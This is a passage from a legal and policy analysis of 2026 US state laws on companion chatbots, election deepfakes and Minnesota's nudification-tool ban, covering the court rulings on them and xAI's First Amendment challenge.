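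| When rules on minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or chatbot is directed to minors | No separate rules | Operator knows or has reason to believe |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users to crisis services | Detect self-harm, including eating disorders; refer users; prevent content that encourages or describes it | Reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm; refer users | Evidence-based detection; refer users; intervene further if they persist |
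| Sexual content for minors | No explicit images; no directly telling a minor to have sex | No explicit content or "suggestive dialogue" | None | No explicit images; no suggesting sex; no simulated romance |
| Engagement techniques for minors | None | Bans excessive praise, romantic bonds, isolation from family, discouraging breaks and others | None | Bans reward schemes that prolong use and guilt-tripping users who want to leave |
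| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | Publish protocol and yearly number of referrals | None | Yearly public report |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Attorney general and injured consumers | Attorney general | Injured users |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages in private suits | Up to $15,000 per day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

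California's law requires fairly little of the developer when the user is an adult like the widow. She knows she is talking to a machine, so the notice rule doesn't apply. The developer still needs a published crisis protocol, a yearly report and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Washington would require a notice every three hours, even for users who know they are talking to a machine.

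Some of the content rules are harder to apply to a general assistant than to a romance app. Washington's protocol covers eating disorders, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that operators will have to tell harmful content from ordinary nutrition advice. Nurses and novelists will also ask a general assistant many legitimate questions about self-harm. The forum expects vague terms such as "suggestive dialogue" to make companies more cautious than the law requires. Oregon's law requires "additional intervention" when a user remains suicidal after a referral but does not define the term.

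New York's penalty grows with time. If a court treated a missing protocol as one continuing violation, a year without one would cost at most about $5.5 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Total liability from the $1,000 damages in California and Oregon grows with the number of people who can show an injury, so a flaw in an assistant with millions of users could cost far more.

### The autumn 2026 laws

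California has already replaced part of SB 243. The chaptered text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) on the California bill-tracking website GovBuddy, keeps the 2025 definition of a companion chatbot but attaches much heavier duties to it. The legislature named the act Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

An operator must determine each user's age, using signals that phones and app stores will send under another California law, or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, a child's chatbot must have no lasting memory, though an operator with suitable safeguards may allow it from age 16. Push notifications must also be off by default, and a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

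The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If the widow had been fifteen, several of these rules would have applied to her conversations.

Two other duties resemble those in frontier-model laws. From July 2027 an operator must complete a child-safety risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A material change in how the chatbot functions or performs counts as a substantial modification, so a frontier developer that updates its assistant several times a year could need several assessments. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots. Independent audits must begin by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million, including most companion startups, are exempt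 until 2032.

A company that bars children altogether is exempt from the risk assessments and audits, but it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Universities that supply a chatbot only for teaching, and employers that supply one only to their staff, are not operators. These exemptions cover the institution, but it is unclear from the text whether the developer that hosts the assistant is still an operator.

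Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so an intentional violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $150 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only over actual harm. SB 243's $1,000 remedy now applies only to the duties that remain in that law.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules on known minors without setting a delayed date, so the deletion would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the replacements don't start until July 1. For the six months in between, California would apparently have no three-hour reminder for children and no chatbot-specific rule on sexual content.

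New York instead wrote a new definition for its second chatbot law, which adds Article 48 to the General Business Law. The law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The definition does not require a relationship, memory or emotional questions. A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", a condition no general assistant meets. New York's attorney general could therefore have difficulty applying Article 47 to ChatGPT but could easily apply Article 48.

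Article 48 protects minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked, by banning features such as pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The widow would get the restricted version of the assistant until she proved her age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to do this, including at least one that doesn't require a government ID. Bot Mutiny puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation.

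Colorado's law and the four others that cover any bot simulating human conversation are similarly broad, so the uncertainty over memory and unprompted questions arises mostly under Oregon's law and New York's first one.

### Character.AI or ChatGPT

Legislators arguably meant these statutes for specialized companion apps. Morrison Foerster reads New York's first law and SB 243 as aimed at systems that simulate companionship, not ordinary task-based chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) supports this reading. It begins its explanation of why the state needed such rules with Character.AI, an app on which users had made millions of personas, including therapists and girlfriends. Under this reading, "companion" keeps its everyday meaning, and a research assistant does not become a companion chatbot because a lonely customer uses it.

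The same analysis weakens the argument, though, by citing xAI's sexually explicit companions, OpenAI's plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT and the suit by Adam Raine's parents. In July 2026, the Assembly committee stated more bluntly that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". It noted that many of these systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily.

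CalMatters (2025) described SB 243 as a law for companies such as OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, wrote that policymakers were also worried about all-purpose services, because people often use them as companions. OpenAI evidently expected some regulation, since it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, which they later shelved.

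The broad reading is stronger in California and Washington. Both legislatures exempted customer service bots and smart speakers, which suggests they knew their definitions would otherwise cover products that people don't usually call companions. A general-purpose assistant fits those definitions much more closely than a smart speaker does. The Assembly committee's view also deserves some weight in interpreting SB 1119, because legislators adopted the old definition unchanged two months after committee staff explained how broad it was. That view is weaker evidence of what legislators meant in 2025, and a staff analysis does not bind a court.

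The narrow reading is more persuasive for Article 47, which exempts tools that companies design and market for other purposes. The market for specialized companion chatbots may also be shrinking. Character.AI barred users under 18 after several lawsuits and was in bankruptcy by October 2026, when state attorneys general asked the court to attach child-safety conditions to any sale (*New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026)).

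### Guidance and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have decided whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a companion chatbot under any of the four statutes. No enforcement action is known under Article 47, which has been in force for more than a year. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on their consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press.

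Guidance on SB 243 may be slow to arrive. The statute gives no agency the power to write rules or bring suits, and the Office of Suicide Prevention just collects reports and posts the data. Questions about coverage will reach a judge only when someone who claims an injury sues. In January, when legislators first tried to amend the law, industry groups complained that nobody had yet had time to see how it worked.

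SB 243 may face constitutional objections, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned no challenge to it in a long review of First Amendment cases in July. Committee staff took the view that the state may regulate the output of an AI system operating on its own, but acknowledged that courts had only begun to consider the question.

An early official answer is most likely to come from New York. Article 48 has a section on rulemaking, and in November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. Companies may not have long to prepare. LaCasse and the Associated Press give January 1, 2027, as Article 48's effective date, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June as the start of the child chatbot protections.

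## Election deepfake laws and the court rulings on them

Chatbot laws mostly apply to the company that runs the product, while election deepfake laws usually apply to the person who distributes a fake. Some election deepfake laws also cover the campaign that pays for the fake or the platform that carries it, but few cover the company that trained the model.

Hawaii wrote that exclusion into Act 191 (2024), which forbade people to recklessly distribute deceptive election advertisements between February of an election year and the general election. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the Act's exemption for "a developer or provider of any technology used in the creation" of such material. The Act also exempted online services, cloud providers and streaming services, unless they knew the content was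 deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. That condition doesn't mention developers, so a company that only supplied a model seems to have been exempt whatever it knew. A company that also ran an online service could have lost its exemption, but only if it intended to deceive people.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on September 17, 2024, after a public argument about a video. In July, Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody, and Elon Musk reposted it. Newsom replied that such videos should be illegal. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

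AB 2655 applied to websites, apps, search engines and social networks with at least a million California users in the past year. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes its requirements. Platforms had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours and act within 72. In the 120 days before an election, they had to take down any reported fake that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Earlier in the campaign, they only had to label it. They also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove copies of content they had already taken down.

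Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to comply. Nobody could use the law against a platform that removed too much.

A general-purpose assistant with a million California users might count as a "digital application" under the statute. But the duties concerned material that users post, so they would have affected a frontier developer mainly if it also ran a video site, a social network or a public feed of generated clips. Google's exposure came from YouTube, not from training Gemini.

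AB 2839 banned distributing realistic fake audio or video that showed a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the distributor for damages, even if the distributor had only reposted it. Broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves, and anyone could publish parody, but both had to be labeled.

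### Section 230 and the appeal over AB 2655

Several challengers joined Kohls, including X, the video site Rumble and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee. On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempts AB 2655. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are online services or that their users supplied the videos, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because taking content down is what publishers do and adding a label resembles editing. He also rejected the reporting duty, partly because it existed only to support the removal and labeling duties.

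While the bill was pending, the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that it would probably face a Section 230 challenge.

Mendez barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble, and the state then agreed not to enforce it against any online service that Section 230 protects. Mendez did not decide the First Amendment objections to the law.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 (No. 25-6138). According to X's brief, the state makes three arguments:

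- AB 2655 gives a platform no choice about content that meets the definition, so the platform isn't exercising a publisher's judgment. X replies that somebody still has to decide whether a video meets the definition, and that Section 230 exists to stop states from taking editorial choices away from platforms.
- The law doesn't require platforms to monitor what users post. X answers that monitoring is only one of the activities Section 230 protects, and that the duty to find copies is a monitoring duty anyway.
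- Platforms are liable for breaking a statute, not for publishing. X points out that this is true of every statutory claim, and that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to several of them, including claims under federal child pornography laws.

X has the stronger position on the third argument, because Section 230 would have very little effect if a state could avoid it by passing a statute.

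In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble and the content creators also ask the court to strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment. The legal basis matters to AI developers because a Section 230 decision would concern videos that users upload, while a First Amendment decision could affect any law that restricts political deepfakes. A First Amendment decision would also bind the trial courts of California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. No decision was known as of early December 2026.

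### AB 2839 and strict scrutiny

On August 29, 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by content, because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally false ones that helped. The law also set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for everyone else. Both sides agreed that such a law must pass at least strict scrutiny.

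California tried to avoid that test by comparing AB 2839 with laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has long allowed. Mendez rejected the comparison because those laws typically require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Defamation law also allows only people who suffered the harm to sue. A privacy nonprofit supporting California compared AB 2839 with laws against misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further than those laws do.

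The state met the first part of strict scrutiny, because Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes threaten it. He cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

California lost on the second part, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available. It had to show that milder measures would fail, and inconvenience was no excuse. Mendez thought the state could have:

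- relied on existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
- banned only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation;
- banned only provably false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting;
- allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue;
- left the job to fact-checkers and opponents, or paid for public education about AI.

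California's expert had testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a correction to catch up. The challengers' expert answered that crowd-sourced fact-checking already works at scale, and gave as examples X's Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot made by the frontier developer xAI. Mendez relied on the challengers' evidence when he ruled against the law.

California also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the law's valid applications should save it. Mendez replied that a law that favors one viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, and that the invalid applications would regularly outweigh the valid ones in any case.

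Finally, the state argued that AB 2839 did not restrict parody, because nobody mistakes a parody for an authentic recording. But its own lawyers had earlier said that a voter might believe the Harris video was real. The law required a disclaimer on parody that could fool people, and its size rules meant that the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Kohls had put the word "parody" in his video's title, so he objected to the disclaimer's size and to being forced to include it. Mendez also held that the law was too vague and that no part of it could remain in force without the rest.

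The Ninth Circuit briefs deal only with AB 2655, which suggests that California has given up on AB 2839.

### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 was milder than AB 2839 in one respect, since it allowed any deepfake that carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park still struck it down on January 30, 2026. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her reasoning at length. Hawaii didn't dispute that less restrictive alternatives existed, but it denied that they would work as well. Its own expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly to the cost. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also found the Act vague because speakers had to guess whether a post created a "risk" of changing votes.

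In September a third federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so a First Amendment ruling in the AB 2655 appeal could settle much of what the three judges decided.

### Minnesota's criminal law

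Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or primary convention if the sharer knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The statute, as quoted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), covers only fakes "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" them.

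Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reshared the Harris video. Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. The Eighth Circuit upheld her decision on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment.

Kohls lost in Minnesota for lack of standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. Provinzino had reasoned that the law didn't apply to him because his own parody label meant the video would deceive nobody. The appeals court also rejected his claim that people might stop sharing his videos, because he had no evidence for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In his California case, the state's attempt to impose a label helped him win.

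Franson had standing because she had reshared the video without a label, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request normally carries. In March, Franson and Kohls asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, and no decision on that petition is known.

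X filed its own suit, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. The court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let the company raise a Section 230 claim in the meantime, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim, again for lack of standing. The law punishes only people who intend to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and X had offered no evidence that it shares deepfakes for that purpose. She wrote that X's own filings suggested it was "agnostic" about its users' motives.

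X has since amended its complaint. Attorney General Keith Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. No ruling on that request was known as of early December 2026.

OpenAI or Google would be in much the same position as X. A company that generates a video at a customer's request doesn't normally care whether the candidate wins, so Minnesota would struggle to convict it. The company would also struggle to show standing to challenge the law.

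### Whether a state could require models to refuse or label

A legislature could instead require companies whose models generate video to refuse any request for a realistic fake that could harm a candidate. Most of Mendez's reasoning about AB 2839 would apply. Whether a law discriminates by content depends on the speech it restricts, regardless of who has to comply. This law would still single out politics and permit flattering fakes, and the same less restrictive alternatives would be available. It would also go further than AB 2839 did, because users couldn't make the video at all, even with a label or just to show to friends.

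Vagueness would be a bigger problem for an AI company than for a platform. According to X's brief, California's lawyers wouldn't say at oral argument whether the Harris video was illegal under AB 2839. An AI company's system would have to make that kind of judgment in seconds, before the video existed and without knowing where the user planned to post it. Mendez worried that AB 2655 would lead platforms to remove too much, because they could face legal action only for removing too little. An AI company with the same incentives might refuse nearly every request that involved a politician.

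A law aimed only at AI companies would also miss a lot of deception. In August 2024 the Harris campaign's account posted a five-second clip in which JD Vance seems to say that the accusation of being anti-union is sometimes true of Republicans. The clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". Anyone can make such a clip with ordinary editing software, and a court applying strict scrutiny could count the law's failure to cover it against the state.

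The Section 230 ruling is much less useful to AI companies because X only hosted videos that its users had made, whereas a company whose model generates a video has arguably helped to create it.

The plaintiffs who won the First Amendment rulings, such as Kohls and The Babylon Bee, were speakers. To rely on those rulings, an AI company would have to show either that its model's output is its own speech or that the law burdens its users' speech. The second looks easier, since Kohls needed an AI voice to make his video. The state could reply that it is regulating a product and that users can say what they like with other tools. None of these election rulings addressed that argument.

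How well a law holds up in court may depend more on the kind of output it covers than on who has to comply. A commentator on MPR News (2026) argued in July that Minnesota's separate ban on nudification tools, which does bind the technology provider, is easier to defend than California's election law because it doesn't restrict political speech. Even so, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked that ban in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

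A law requiring AI companies to label election deepfakes would have a better chance in court than one requiring them to refuse to generate the videos. Mendez objected partly because California's disclaimer drowned out the message, and a small mark in the corner of a video wouldn't do that. However, he also relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that applies strict scrutiny when a state forces people to disclose facts in noncommercial speech. An AI company could argue that a visible mark puts the state's words into its customer's video. The state would answer that the mark discloses a fact about a commercial product, a kind of disclosure courts often let states require. A requirement to embed hidden data in the file would be easiest to defend, but voters watching the ad on television wouldn't see it.

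## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and xAI's challenge to it

Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, applies to whoever owns or controls the software and puts no duty on the user who makes the request. The state's election law, by contrast, punishes people who share deepfakes. HF 1606 has no exception for general-purpose products, so it covers frontier developers more clearly than the laws on voices, companions or elections do. xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, to stop him from enforcing it.

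### What HF 1606 forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" in two parts. Someone must alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part not shown in an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person. People are identifiable if they or anyone else could recognize them in the picture, or if personal information displayed with it identifies them. The definition therefore excludes cartoons and pictures of invented people.

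The legislature took its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statutes. The definition covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, a list legislators wrote for cases of unwanted touching. Much of the litigation is about the consequences of including body parts that people commonly show at swimming pools.

Minnesota prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image on a user's behalf. It also prohibits advertising a service that does either. Tennessee's tool clause depends on what a product is mainly for, but Minnesota's ban has no such test. Anyone who owns or controls an assistant used almost entirely for spreadsheets and essays therefore violates the ban if the assistant nudifies even one image for a user.

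The only exemption is for services that require "technical skill", meaning that a human who controls the output uses substantial individual skill and judgment. It covers a retoucher who paints a nude body by hand in Photoshop, but not somebody who types a sentence into Grok. Photoshop itself is harder to classify because it can also edit pictures from a typed prompt, so it doesn't always require skill.

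The words "other service" are broad enough to cover a developer that runs its model for another company's app. That company controls the app and the developer controls the model, so the state could apparently pursue either. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a worse position, because it arguably still owns the software but cannot stop people from misusing it once they have downloaded it. No court is known to have ruled on either situation.

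The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The people depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. Minnesota's courts can hear such a suit if either side lives in the state. A Minnesotan could therefore try to sue over a picture that a stranger made in Ohio, so a company that blocked only its Minnesota users would still face some risk.

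### Liability without fault

The ban doesn't use the word "knowingly" or anything like it, so it imposes strict liability. A company that stops 99.9% of attempts is liable for the rest, and it gets no credit for careful safeguards, banning the user afterward or deleting the picture.

xAI might have argued that a company doesn't "allow" something it knows nothing about, much as a landlord doesn't allow a burglary. The trouble is that the second prohibition, on nudifying an image for a user, omits that word, and it describes what Grok does when it sends back an edited photograph. Minnesota hasn't offered a softer reading either. When xAI complained in court about the missing state of mind, the state defended strict liability on the facts and did not say that the law requires knowledge.

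xAI calculated in its complaint that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion in penalties, TechSpot reported. That is the maximum, and a judge could set the penalty far lower, partly because the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Even 1% of the maximum would be $500 million.

### Grok's image editing

The legislators who began the bill had specialized apps in mind. At a House committee hearing on February 19, 2026, three women testified that a man they had all known and trusted had used such software on photographs of them and dozens of others. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, told the committee that more than 24 million people had used nudify apps in a single month.

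By the next hearing, on March 26, the committee papers also covered Grok. RAINN's written testimony described an image editor on "a prominent social media site" that had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to know that the bill would bind a general-purpose developer as well as the makers of undressing apps when they voted 197 to 1 for it.

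Later documents have repeated the estimate without naming its author. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) takes it from RAINN, which attributed it only to "a study". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies harmful content on social networks, published the original estimate in January 2026. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account had posted on X between December 29 and January 8. They classed about 65% of the sample as sexualized and applied that share to the total.

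The figure is good evidence of volume, but it is not a count of pictures that HF 1606 would forbid. The researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. They didn't look at the prompts or the source photographs, so they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had agreed to it, or whether the original already showed as much skin.

California's attorney general quickly opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and the US Senate soon voted unanimously for a bill to let victims of such images sue, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review. Victims have also sued xAI under other laws.

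xAI says that it shares the goal. Its policies forbid nonconsensual nude images of real people, and it has sued users who got around its filters. Its complaint, as the state's brief cites it, says that in 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse images, and that 244 arrests had followed. According to News From The States, xAI doesn't object to a ban on *distributing* fake nudes of people who haven't consented. It objects to a law that covers a good deal more than that.

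### Whose speech a generated image is

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no free speech claim. It says Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, is a product, and that only the people who write prompts are expressing anything. The state supports this by quoting xAI's complaint, in which the company calls the output "images and videos that users create".

It also cites several cases about code that functions as a device. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that Congress could ban tools for breaking copy protection, and compared selling them to selling lock picks. Another ruled in 2026 that computer files for 3D-printing guns were not expressive. By this reasoning, HF 1606 regulates a feature, as a safety rule might regulate a car, and what the pictures show doesn't matter.

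The comparison to lock picks and gun files is weaker than it looks, because an image generator makes pictures, which are one of the oldest kinds of protected expression. xAI relied on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Minnesota correctly answered that the plaintiff in that case was a newspaper, which was plainly engaged in expression, but the decision also shows that a state can burden speech by burdening the materials used to produce it.

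Even if only xAI's users are speaking, the law still restricts their speech, so Minnesota also needs to establish that xAI may not raise its users' rights. Normally a party can assert only its own rights. Courts relax that rule when a challenger claims that a law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may forbid, provided the challenger will argue the point with conviction. Minnesota says xAI can't do so because it bans and sues people for nudifying others, which makes it their opponent.

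xAI's interests conflict with those of a man who uses its tool to make a fake nude of his neighbor, but not obviously with those of someone who wants a joke picture of a shirtless senator. The overbreadth claim is about the second group. The Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a Virginia law on behalf of their customers in 1988, which is a fairly close precedent. xAI also faces the penalties itself, unlike X in its suit over the election law.

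Minnesota says the pictures are the users' content, but that would strengthen xAI's claim to protection under Section 230, which HF 1606 expressly leaves unchanged. Treating the pictures as xAI's own speech would strengthen the company's First Amendment claim but make its Section 230 defense much weaker. xAI has not had to choose between these positions so far because its suit relies only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

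### Whether the law depends on content

The two sides also disagree about whether strict scrutiny applies. xAI says HF 1606 is content-based because nobody can tell whether a picture breaks the law without looking at what it shows. Minnesota says the law is content-neutral because its purpose is to prevent a harm, it treats politicians and pop stars alike, and the Supreme Court has held that nudity is not inherently expressive.

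xAI has the better of this, I think most courts would say, at least on the text. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that draws lines by subject matter is normally content-based whatever the legislature's motive was. But the skill exemption gives Minnesota a real argument. A retoucher may lawfully make by hand the very picture that Grok may not make, so the law does seem to regulate the method and not the image.

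The same exemption weakens Minnesota's argument that later remedies, such as takedown requests and prosecutions, come too late. The state says the injury happens when somebody creates the picture, before anyone shares it, but a handmade fake would injure its subject at that moment just as much. Minnesota's best answer is scale, since few people have the skill to make such a picture by hand, whereas Grok returns one in seconds to anyone who asks.

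The state's case rests mostly on that argument about timing. xAI pointed to existing laws as less restrictive alternatives, including Minnesota's own ban on sharing sexual deepfakes and the federal Take It Down Act. Minnesota replied that those laws respond to the harm without stopping it at its source. More than half of victims never learn who made the pictures, according to RAINN. At a hearing in August, the state's lawyer, Janine Kimble, said those laws work only if somebody sees an image, reports it and locates it, and the user is within reach of a court. This is a stronger showing than California made for its election law, where the challengers could point to corrections and fact-checking, because fact-checking can't undo the harm of a fake nude picture.

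If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the Minnesota Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *State v. Casillas* would help the state less than its brief suggests. The court upheld Minnesota's law against revenge porn (sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent) under that test, but it relied on the law's limits. The law covered only people who intentionally shared an image and knew or should have known that the person in it had not consented, and it listed several exemptions. HF 1606 has none of those limits.

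### Consent, satire and swimming trunks

The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reported that xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the judge, "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves." Minnesota doesn't deny this but argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera, so the law takes away a tool without preventing her from having the picture. The state borrows this reasoning from the copy-protection case, in which the judges were not persuaded by the example of a teacher who could not copy a clip from a DVD but could still play the disc in class.

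xAI's examples of satire were pictures of politicians in a reflecting pool and in a boxing ring, and one of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says that HF 1606 exempts parody completely because it covers only pictures realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. But the test is whether that person would believe the *body part* belongs to the politician. A viewer could know that a senator never boxed and still believe the bare chest in the picture is his. The state seems to partly concede this, since it adds that a satirist could make the strongman picture in Photoshop.

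Minnesota says the law protects people's choice about what to show, so a swimmer photographed in a Speedo has no complaint, but a man photographed in a suit does if software puts him in a Speedo. The principle is coherent and covers humiliating pictures that stop short of nudity, but it also means the state itself reads the law as banning some images of people in swimwear. If the meaning of "intimate part" is in doubt, Minnesota wants the judge to ask the state's supreme court, which could adopt a narrower meaning.

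Critics of xAI have made some of the same objections. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) called the technology terrible but also called the law "very badly drafted".

Examples of the law restricting protected speech won't by themselves win a facial challenge under *Moody*, because the court must weigh them against the law's valid uses, and child sexual abuse images and obscenity have no First Amendment protection. Minnesota could cite xAI's own figures for the unlawful images, but xAI had said only that there were "many" lawful ones, and its evidence was a single declaration and a copy of its policy. This may be the weakest part of xAI's case, though the company could fix it by counting the lawful images.

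### What a toolmaker has to know

The strict liability point could matter most to other developers. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may clarify some limits on regulating AI, and the article's summary highlights the state of mind an AI company must have to be liable.

The main precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in the shop, even if he didn't know what was in it. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, reasoning that a bookseller who could go to jail for a book he hadn't read would stock only books he had read, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. The Court required some scienter (a culpable state of mind) but didn't say how much.

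*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires a state prosecuting someone for threats to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and the jury that convicted him was told to decide only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The First Amendment does not protect threats, but without a requirement to prove the speaker's state of mind, people would be afraid to say lawful things that sound like threats.

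Both were criminal cases, while HF 1606 is civil, but that difference helps Minnesota only a little. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, even in a private lawsuit for money. A $500,000 penalty per picture would also deter a company at least as much as most damages awards.

The chilling effect is also fairly easy to see in an image generator. A filter can't always tell a bad request from a lawful one, so a company that must pay for each bad request it misses will set the filter to refuse similar lawful ones too, such as requests for beach photographs and medical drawings. xAI has already limited Grok in Minnesota because of the law, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

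Minnesota replies that xAI, unlike an innocent bookseller, designed the tool, can inspect each picture before delivering it, and knows from its own reports that users make illegal ones in bulk. The state wrote that the company "cannot play the proverbial ostrich". The facts support much of this argument. They suggest that xAI would lose under a law that required recklessness, but they don't show that Minnesota may omit that requirement. Without it, a small company with excellent safeguards would be liable on the same terms if one clever user got around them.

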